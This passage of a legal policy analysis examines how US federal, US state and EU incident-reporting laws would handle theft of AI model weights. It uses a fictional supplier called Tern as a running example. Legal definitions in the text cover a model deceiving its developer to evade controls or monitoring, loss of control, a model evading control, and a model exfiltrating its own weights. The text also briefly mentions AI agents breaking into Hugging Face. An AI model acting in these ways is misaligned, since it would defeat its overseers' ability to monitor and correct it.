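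This division of duties depends on customers learning of a breach. Suppose an intruder breaks into a host and reads the prompts of several hundred banks and hospitals. Each customer would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that someone had gained access through the host. But the evidence is in the host's logs, and CIRCIA doesn't require the host to share it, so the 72 hours may never start if the host says nothing.

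The host would usually have to report its own loss to CISA, which could then warn others. Early warning is one of CISA's stated purposes for the rule. Customers have to rely on their contracts for a direct warning. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) advises firms to require prompt notice from their suppliers of anything that might trigger a CIRCIA report. A large bank can insist on that, but a rural hospital buying a standard cloud service probably has to accept the provider's terms.

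### Copied weights under the proposal

Secretly copying a model's weights would very likely count as a substantial incident, even if service to customers continued, because a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough by itself. CISA says that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify. One of its examples is the deliberate, unauthorised removal of sensitive data by downloading it to a flash drive or an online storage account, which is almost exactly how a host's employee would steal a model.

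Whether a loss is substantial depends on the type and volume of data as well as the impact, so the theft of a leading model's weights should qualify easily, but the theft of a small, outdated model might not. The firm might still have to report the smaller theft later if the thief leaked the weights or credibly threatened to. A firm that paid to prevent a leak would have to report the payment within 24 hours if the attack met the definition of ransomware.

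Who must report depends on whose systems were breached, because all four results refer to the covered firm's own systems or operations. If a thief copies the weights from the developer's servers, the developer reports. If the thief copies them from accounts that a host runs, as on Bedrock, the host has suffered the loss of confidentiality and must report it. The developer may then have no duty to report and no right under CIRCIA to hear about the theft, because the machines aren't its own. A developer that rents bare servers and administers them itself would probably have to report, since it could hardly deny that those are its systems.

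If the rule covers a deployer that keeps its own copy of the weights, that deployer would have to report their theft from its servers. A covered hospital would have to report, but a small software company might not, even though the developer would lose just as much in both cases.

The proposal also exempts incidents that someone causes in good faith while acting at the request of the system's owner. If a testing contractor accidentally takes a service offline during an authorised attack, neither the developer nor its customers have to report it. This sensible exemption applies only if the owner authorised the test beforehand and the tester stayed within the owner's request.

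### Objections, and what CISA signalled

According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies objected that the proposal would cover too many firms, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, do little to align with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims.

CISA planned online town halls on the rule for March and April 2026 but held them in June instead. A lapse in its parent department's funding caused the delay, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, say officials promised few changes but kept asking speakers for exact wording and objective criteria. The lawyers take this as a sign that CISA is considering clarifications, and they expect the core requirements to survive.

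Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test, which covers any large firm in a critical infrastructure sector, but CISA didn't commit to doing so. The change would matter less for AI than it seems, because developers that sell to the federal government would still meet the information technology test. Depending on what software it sells, a large developer with no government customers could fall outside the rule, although its weights might be just as dangerous if stolen.

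The worry about volume has some basis. CISA expected more than 200,000 reports by 2033, at a cost of over $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That averages at least 20,000 a year, compared with about 240 mandatory reports a year under the defence clause. Even at that lower volume, the Cyber Crime Center struggled to get complete answers from firms. But limiting reports to critical systems, as some have proposed, would be a mistake for AI, and CISA should reject that limit again, as it did in 2024. A developer might not regard a research cluster as critical, since no customer depends on it, yet the cluster could hold the weights of its newest model.

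Speakers also complained about how much a firm must report within 72 hours. Officials answered that a firm can file what it knows and add the rest later. They seemed more open to requiring less information, partly because a collection of reports describing firms' defences and unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. This is a good reason to shorten the form. CISA needs to know how a thief got in so it can warn other firms, but it has much less need for a diagram of how a developer stores its weights.

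The strongest complaint is about duplication. A federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements in 2023, Bright Defense reports. CIRCIA lets a firm skip the report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the 2024 proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify, according to Fein and colleagues. At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not offer to loosen the "substantially similar" test.

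The defence clause is the obvious candidate for an agreement, since it also has a 72-hour limit and applies to the largest group in the proposal. But the other agency must be able to pass the report to CISA before CISA's own deadline, so a contractor that reports to the Department of Defense in the 71st hour leaves the Department one hour to forward the report. The two 72-hour periods can also start on different days. CISA could solve this by accepting the contractor's filing with the Department as on time and letting the two agencies arrange the transfer.

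National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in late September that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the CIRCIA rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The rule's text is not yet public, so nobody outside the government can tell how many reports this will eliminate.

### Europe's staged reports

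The European Union has already adopted the approach that CISA's officials described, in which a short first notice is followed by fuller ones. Member states apply NIS2, a 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors, through their national laws. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

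| Law | First notice | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller notice |
| DORA, Article 19 | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the fuller notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | For an exploited flaw, 14 days after a fix is available; for a severe incident, one month after the fuller notice |

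(DORA itself leaves the deadlines to a supplementary regulation, which the Commission adopted in October 2024.)

**NIS2** generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors listed in its annexes. They report to a national authority or response team, which should reply within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if asked. The 24-hour warning needs to include little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. This definition is broader than CIRCIA's because it includes potential harm.

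The directive's annexes list cloud companies, so a host is covered, but they don't list AI developers as such. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud company, because the directive defines the term broadly and its introductory text mentions software offered as a service. One that only trains models and hands them to others probably isn't covered. As with CIRCIA, a deployer's position depends on its sector, and a sizeable hospital is likely to be covered.

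A 2024 Commission regulation defines which incidents are significant for cloud companies and some other digital firms, and its definition fits weight theft well. An incident is significant if it has led, or could lead, to the loss of the firm's own trade secrets. Weights that a developer keeps confidential should qualify as a trade secret, so a developer that counts as a cloud company would have to report silent copying. A host holds someone else's trade secret, but a second test covers any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its cloud service.

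The general definition applies to covered deployers outside these digital sectors. A hospital whose licensed copy of a model was stolen might suffer no disruption or loss, but it should arguably still report the theft, because it could do considerable damage to another company, the developer. The hospital's lawyers may overlook this because the rule usually concerns patients.

NIS2 also requires firms, where appropriate, to tell the people who use their services about incidents likely to harm those services. This duty helps customers when a host goes offline, but it does little for a developer whose weights have been stolen. Copying weights unnoticed doesn't interrupt the service, and the developer supplies the host rather than buying from it.

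**DORA** puts the duty to report on banks, insurers and other financial firms. If a major incident affects their clients' financial interests, they must tell the clients too. Developers and hosts count as technology suppliers under DORA. Article 30 requires a bank's contract to oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the supplier's service, free or at a price agreed in advance. Where the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set out what the supplier has to report to the bank.

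CIRCIA leaves this kind of notice between companies to negotiation. The notice goes to the bank, though, and a developer supplying the host has no matching right to be notified by the bank or the host. European supervisors also oversee the technology suppliers that the financial system depends on most. Their first list, in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

Copying model weights from a bank's own servers would probably be a major incident under DORA. A major incident must affect critical services, and a successful malicious break-in to a financial firm's systems meets that condition. The break-in is then major if it could lead to data loss. If the thief copied the weights from a hosting provider's servers instead, the bank would probably have nothing to report unless its own data or critical services were affected.

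**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers products rather than services, so hosts mostly fall outside it. It applies to a developer that sells an app or other software in the EU, and it also covers the remote computing that the app needs to work. It is less clear whether a file of weights sold alone counts as software, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. A deployer that builds a model into a product and sells it under its own name becomes the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

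Manufacturers must report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Copying weights from a training cluster is normally neither, because it doesn't make the developer's app less secure. But if the thief got in through a flaw in server software, the maker of that software must report the flaw once it has reliable evidence of the attack. The authorities would then know how the thief got in, but they might never learn what was taken.

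The Act comes closest to giving Tern's customers the warning they need. The stolen login could let a thief run malicious code on customers' systems, so if Tern sold its software in Europe, the theft would arguably count as a severe incident. Tern would then have to inform the authorities and the affected users, who should include its two other developers if their logins were on the same laptop. As a small firm, Tern wouldn't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but it would still have to report the incident.

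Article 13 of the Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell the component's maker. This includes the maintainers of open-source components, which are common in AI software. The duty starts only in December 2027, with most of the rest of the Act. Until then, a manufacturer may have to report an exploited flaw to the authorities, but the Act won't require it to tell the component's maker or maintainers, who are best placed to fix it.

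### One theft, four reports

EU reporting laws overlap, as US laws do. DORA replaces NIS2 reporting for financial firms, which removes one duplication, but several companies may still have to report the same theft.

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the software that a host uses to run models. The intruder copies a developer's weights and reads prompts that a bank's staff sent to the model, some of which contain customers' names. The host reports to its national authority under NIS2. The bank may have to report to its financial supervisor under DORA, and to a data protection authority within 72 hours under the EU's privacy law. The software's maker reports the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act. An American host and bank might also have to report to CISA.

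Each authority receives different information, because the host knows about the weights, the bank knows what was in the prompts, and the software maker knows about the flaw. None of these laws requires anyone to tell the developer, who has lost the most and could start looking for copies. The EU AI Act has its own reporting duties, but a developer that doesn't know about a theft can't report it.

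In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that firms file incident reports through a single portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The portal would spare firms from filing the same facts several times and could help officials notice when separate reports describe the same attack. A developer whose model is hosted by another company would still depend on its contract with that company to be told of an attack.

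## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws explicitly mention model weights, unlike the infrastructure laws in the previous section. But they would make developers report far fewer thefts than the infrastructure laws would, because they require a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to a death or an injury.

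California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following one template, to which Illinois adds mandatory independent audits.

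### What counts as a critical safety incident

The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. California's definition of a critical safety incident, available on the legal research site CounselStack, has four categories:

1. **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, "that results in death or bodily injury".
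2. **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. **Loss of control:** a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

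New York and Illinois use the same four categories in the same words.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
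- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Stealing a copy of weights worth $2 billion doesn't count as a catastrophe under this definition, because a person did the stealing. The theft would have to fall under the weights category, which requires an injury.

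A single injury is enough to make the theft reportable, however long after the theft it happens. But the developer has to hear about the injury and connect it with a copy of the weights on machines it can't monitor. Suppose that, after the break-in through Tern, the fictional supplier of monitoring software, the developer confirms on 12 June that the thief copied the weights, but knows of no injury. It would have to tell CISA by 15 June under CIRCIA's proposed rule, but would have nothing to report under the state laws.

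On 1 September, a gang uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and the attack injures a patient. On 20 September, investigators tell the developer which model the gang used. The developer now has until 23 September to report in New York and Illinois, and until 5 October in California. The states would learn of the theft more than three months after the developer did. Even then, the developer's lawyers might argue that the injury resulted from the gang's attack rather than the theft.

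All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the theft of model weights isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so on a literal reading the 24-hour rule can't apply before the first injury. These laws wouldn't require a developer to call the police if it knew thieves were about to use its model against a hospital, although it probably would.

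The definition also fits other incidents in the supply chain poorly. The weights category doesn't cover a stranger who uses a tester's password or a rival who runs a distillation campaign, since neither obtains the weights. A customer who uses a model for extortion is supervising it, so the extortion isn't a catastrophe under the definition, however large the victim's loss. Misuse is more clearly covered when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but only if the weapon causes harm on the required scale.

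Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, but it is hard to satisfy. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that it covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The three laws compared

The details in the table come from the CounselStack copy of California's reporting section, the amended RAISE Act on the New York State Senate website, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's penalty clause is as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

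| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
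| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Required content | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | Same | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description (the reporting form also covers internal use) |
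| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt, including after the office passes a report to another public body | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| First public summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

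The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these clauses for failing to do so. This revenue threshold is poorly suited to weight theft, since a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's and the start-up may have weaker security.

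California's deadline is long and starts late. City & State New York (2025) reports that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, so a developer can finish its investigation before the 15 days begin. Some defence contractors delayed their reports in the same way. New York and Illinois avoid this by starting the 72 hours when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

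None of the three states requires much information. A developer could comply with a few sentences that leave out how the thief got in, what software the thief exploited and which other companies use it. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. Few of the reports from defence contractors had a follow-up, so optional updates will probably add very little information.

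The states can pass reports to other parts of government, but the reporting sections don't provide for warnings to other companies. If a thief got into one developer's servers through a flaw in widely used software, other developers would have to learn about the flaw some other way. Arnold and Llerena recommend that governments have the power to warn vulnerable companies. That power would be worth adding even if the definition stayed the same.

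An incident that qualifies in all three states produces reports to four offices, counting the Illinois Attorney General. Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, although New York would still want copies of the reports and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires audits. (A later section covers federal bills that would displace the state laws.)

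Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't yet see how many developers have filed. California's first summary will be anonymous and aggregated. If it shows no thefts of model weights, that will mean only that no developer reported a theft that led to someone being injured.

### How New York dropped theft without harm

New York's legislature began with a much wider trigger for reporting. A draft of the RAISE Act from 3 June 2025, which the New York State Senate published as print A, required large developers to disclose a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably believing that it had occurred. These incidents included the theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access to them, even if nobody was hurt.

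The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct by an AI model with limited human involvement.

Lawmakers replaced print A on 9 June 2025 and passed the bill on 12 June, according to Open States. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that the passed version kept the clause on theft and the same condition about increased risk. ASIS International reported at the time that companies would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous model. The bill therefore made a theft reportable even if no harm had followed, as long as the theft met the condition about increased risk.

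The condition about increased risk would have caused disputes. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the theft of its weights would have been good evidence of increased risk. If the tests showed no such ability, the developer could have called the theft a commercial loss and not reported it.

The passed version also covered "unauthorized use of a frontier model", with the same condition. This might have included the stranger with a tester's password and perhaps a distillation campaign. In the New York State Senate text of that version, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing used to produce it cost more than $5 million.

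Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it in 2026. New York governors often use such changes, called "chapter amendments", as an alternative to a veto (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Hochul had proposed adopting California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only of definite incidents, according to City & State New York. Legislative leaders got the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test restored.

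Governor Hochul signed an amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the act's list of incidents with California's definition. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

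For stolen weights, the legislature got the reporting deadline it wanted but not the trigger, which was more important. Reporting within 72 hours instead of 15 days makes little difference if the reporting period starts months after the developer learns of the theft.

New York's amended law allows the new office to write rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require developers to report thefts that haven't injured anyone. Developers would object that the legislature had just removed that duty, and a court might agree.

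### Should a report have to wait for harm?

The best argument for a narrow trigger is that "unauthorized access" to weights can be trivial. An engineer who opens the wrong folder because of a permissions error has arguably had unauthorized access. Without the injury requirement, a large developer might have to assess many such events and report them within 72 hours, sometimes while its security staff were still dealing with a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum cites similar concerns when it argues for narrow definitions in general.

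As with CIRCIA, detailed reports could also help an attacker, and several state offices could hold copies. Exempting the reports from public records requests doesn't protect them from hackers. The offices may also have few people who can use the reports. Arnold and Llerena oppose the harm requirement, but they accept that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security matters, and that reporting rapidly can interfere with containing an incident.

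These objections are weaker against the state laws than against CIRCIA. CISA's proposal would cover firms across 16 sectors, while the state laws cover only companies that train models above a very high computing threshold. The description they require is short enough that it needn't reveal the flaw. A legislature could also exclude cases like an engineer opening the wrong folder while still covering theft, for example by requiring reports only when a developer reasonably believes that someone has copied the weights or broken in to reach them.

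Arnold and Llerena argue that governments would learn little new from reports limited to deaths and massive damage. They also object to reporting duties that apply only once a company has established complicated facts, because reports are supposed to help the government establish those facts. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm.

The timing strengthens their case. In the first days after a theft, police can look for the copy, and other developers can check their logs for the same intruder. By the time someone is injured, the thief may have passed the weights on to many people. An analysis for the California Legislature gave the purpose of reporting as tracking "severe or high-risk events" and handling them promptly. The theft of a leading model is a high-risk event on the day it happens, so the definition seems to defeat that purpose.

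The harm requirement also discourages developers from investigating. If a developer's duty to report starts only when it connects an injury with the stolen copy, looking for that connection can only add to its legal work. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments, which a company may skip or do badly if it has to report only what the assessments find.

They suggest a short first notice when a fuller report would interfere with containing the incident, with details to follow once the incident is over or when officials ask. This would suit weight theft well. They would also allow longer deadlines for many incidents, but that would be a mistake for the first notice of a theft, because stolen files can spread quickly.

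Requiring companies to report incidents even when no one has been injured also seems workable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, discussed in the next section, requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories, so several of the companies covered by the state laws have already accepted such a duty.

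Supporters of the state laws could reply that the laws also protect weights through safety frameworks. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights, and can be fined for not following it. In Illinois, outside auditors will check compliance every year from 2028, and the developer must publish the auditors' report and send the state a copy. If a theft happened because a developer ignored its framework, the audit might reveal it. But that could be a year later, and the developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

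### When someone other than the developer finds the theft

The state laws require the developer to report a theft, even if the thief copied the weights from someone else's servers. The rule proposed under CIRCIA would instead require a report from the firm whose systems the thief entered. An advantage of the states' approach is that one company, which knows the model well, is responsible for every authorised copy. But the developer's deadline depends on what it knows, and the first evidence of a theft may be in another company's logs.

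If a company hosting another developer's model discovers that an employee has copied the model's weights, these laws don't require it to tell the state or the developer. A host that also trains frontier models is itself a frontier developer, but it must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". On the natural reading, that excludes incidents involving a model it runs for another company.

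A contractor such as Tern has no duty either, nor does a hospital that runs its own licensed copy. Fine-tuning the copy wouldn't normally give the hospital a duty. In California and New York, an organization is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power itself. Illinois's wording is less clear but probably means the same thing.

None of the three laws has a flow-down rule like the one in the defence clause, so a developer that wants a host or contractor to tell it about a theft has to require this in the contract.

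Members of the public can also use each law's reporting form, so a host, contractor or deployer can choose to report to the state. But the agencies must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The form also calls for an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a host that has seen weights leave its servers but knows of no injury cannot give a good one.

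The host's report may also not be confidential, because the exemptions cover only reports of a "critical safety incident". If nobody has been hurt, the report may not qualify, and a journalist could ask to see it. A host worried about losing customers would probably prefer to call the developer, which could at least start looking for the copy.

New York also dropped a proposed protection for suppliers' employees. Print A would have barred a developer's contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who told the developer or the Attorney General about a substantial risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such section. Illinois forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report violations of its AI law in good faith, but a theft that injures nobody isn't necessarily a violation.

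New York also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield think this lets companies hedge their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. That is fair if a host did lose the weights. But a developer could blame the host in its report without the state hearing from the host.

A large developer could fix part of this through its safety framework, which must already describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. In the framework, it could promise to require its hosts and suppliers to tell it about any suspected theft of weights within 24 hours, and to report confirmed thefts to the state even if no one was hurt. No state requires these promises, but a developer that published them could be fined for breaking them.

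## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, defines a reportable incident by the harm it causes, much as the American state laws do. Several of the largest developers have signed a code of practice under the Act that gives them five days to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was injured. But the code defers to the Act's definition of a reportable incident, so a developer could argue that it never promised to report a theft that harmed nobody.

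### Two duties with different starting dates

The Act distinguishes models from the systems that companies build on them and sets a separate reporting duty for each. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. Both duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model or system.

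The table uses Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* for Article 55 and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
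| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Starting date | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 55. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, set the later dates for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These dates are December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. Even if Article 73 formally applies already, providers should have little or nothing to report under it yet, because the amendments postponed the rules that make a system high-risk.

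Both duties use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
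- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline. The draft gives "indirectly" a broad meaning. If a system gives a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor's decision then harms a patient, that is a serious incident, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). On this reading, a theft of weights could become reportable when someone uses the stolen copy to cause harm, which is also when it becomes reportable in California.

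*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes one system and one event cause each incident. The paper is concerned with AI systems that interact, but security incidents in a supply chain have a similar problem, since a theft at one company may lead to harm at another months later. The draft also explicitly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). In November 2025, the Commission published a separate template for reporting under that article, based on the code of practice (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

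### What signatories must report, and when

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines.

Under Commitment 9, signatories must look for incidents outside their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also help downstream companies, users and others report incidents to the signatory or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". Because of that qualifier, the code doesn't clearly oblige a developer to set up a channel.

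The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration (unauthorised access or copying) of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

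The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link between the model and the harm is enough to start it. This is closer to New York's rule than California's. The code allows an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

The first report must give:

1. the dates of the incident, or the best estimates
2. the harm and who suffered it
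3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or plans to do
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do.

If a developer doesn't yet have some of the information, it notes this in the report. It can provide the root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses.

The last item in the first report could help other companies in the supply chain. After the break-in through Tern, the fictional supplier of monitoring software, the developer could recommend that the AI Office warn Tern's other customers. But the code doesn't require the developer to recommend this, or the AI Office to act on it.

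Signatories must update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These fixed deadlines improve on the American defence clause, under which few reports had any follow-up. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the wider risks. A developer can therefore close its report on a theft even if it never recovers the stolen copy. Developers must keep their records for at least five years.

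The code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The law firm act legal doubts that this principle will necessarily hold in practice (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The principle offers little protection if the report reveals that the developer broke the Act's separate requirement for adequate cybersecurity.

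### Is a theft without harm a serious incident?

The code defines exfiltration of weights as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from their secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Access alone therefore counts, even if no files are taken. In Tern's case, the developer found on 12 June that someone had used a stolen login to reach the server holding the weights. If it reasonably suspected that the intruder had accessed the weights, it would have to tell the AI Office by 17 June, two days later than under CISA's proposed rule.

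The deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach. This wording fits ordinary theft badly, because the model is what the thief takes and plays no part in causing the breach. The better reading is that the deadline still covers theft by humans, since the reference to an unauthorised actor suggests that the drafters meant to include it.

A bigger problem is the definition of "serious incident". Commitment 9 applies to serious incidents, and under the code's glossary, any term defined in Article 3 of the Act keeps that meaning even if the code seems to suggest another. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches does not correspond to any harm in the Act's definition, unlike the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

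On a strict reading, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until it led to a listed harm. The developer might argue that copying doesn't harm property, since it still has its own files. The AI Office could answer that losing a trade secret worth billions is serious harm to property, but it would have to persuade a court.

The argument for a broader reading starts from the code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On the strict reading, the five-day deadline would do little except shorten the 15-day deadline for some breaches that harm health, property or rights, and there would be no reason to mention exfiltration of weights. Signatories should therefore report a theft of weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt. A signatory that failed to do so would break a promise, but the Commission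 could fine it only for breaching the Act, where the narrower definition would matter. Official guidance that weight theft counts as serious harm to property would help, but only an amendment to the Act would settle the question.

The five-day deadline may also cover some misuse by customers, because the code lists cyberattacks alongside exfiltration. A developer that learned a customer had used its model in a serious attack on another firm would probably have to report the attack. The deadline doesn't seem to cover distillation, since a rival that trains on a model's outputs never gets access to its weights.

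### From a deployer to the AI Office

Once the high-risk rules apply, a report can start with the organisation that uses the system. Suppose an ambulance service uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A small company built the software on a developer's general-purpose model, which runs on a host's machines. In March 2028 an intruder breaks into the host and changes the company's standing instructions to the model. The software then ranks a heart attack as minor, and the patient dies.

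Article 26(5) of the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the national authority. Agent Liability EU, an unofficial compliance guide, adds that deployers must notify the provider even if they only have reason to think that a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An ambulance service that uses AI to dispatch ambulances may be the first to see a problem, but may notice only that an ambulance arrived late. If staff attribute the delay to a dispatcher's mistake, they may not report it to the provider.

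If the ambulance service does tell the software company, the company must report to the national authority. It must do so as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, and within ten days of learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it can't change the system in a way that might affect later study of the cause until it has told the authorities. (The deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so a slow ambulance service might use up some of the company's time.)

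The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of the death, but Article 73 doesn't require the notice to name the underlying model. The company may not know about the intruder either, since the evidence is in the host's logs.

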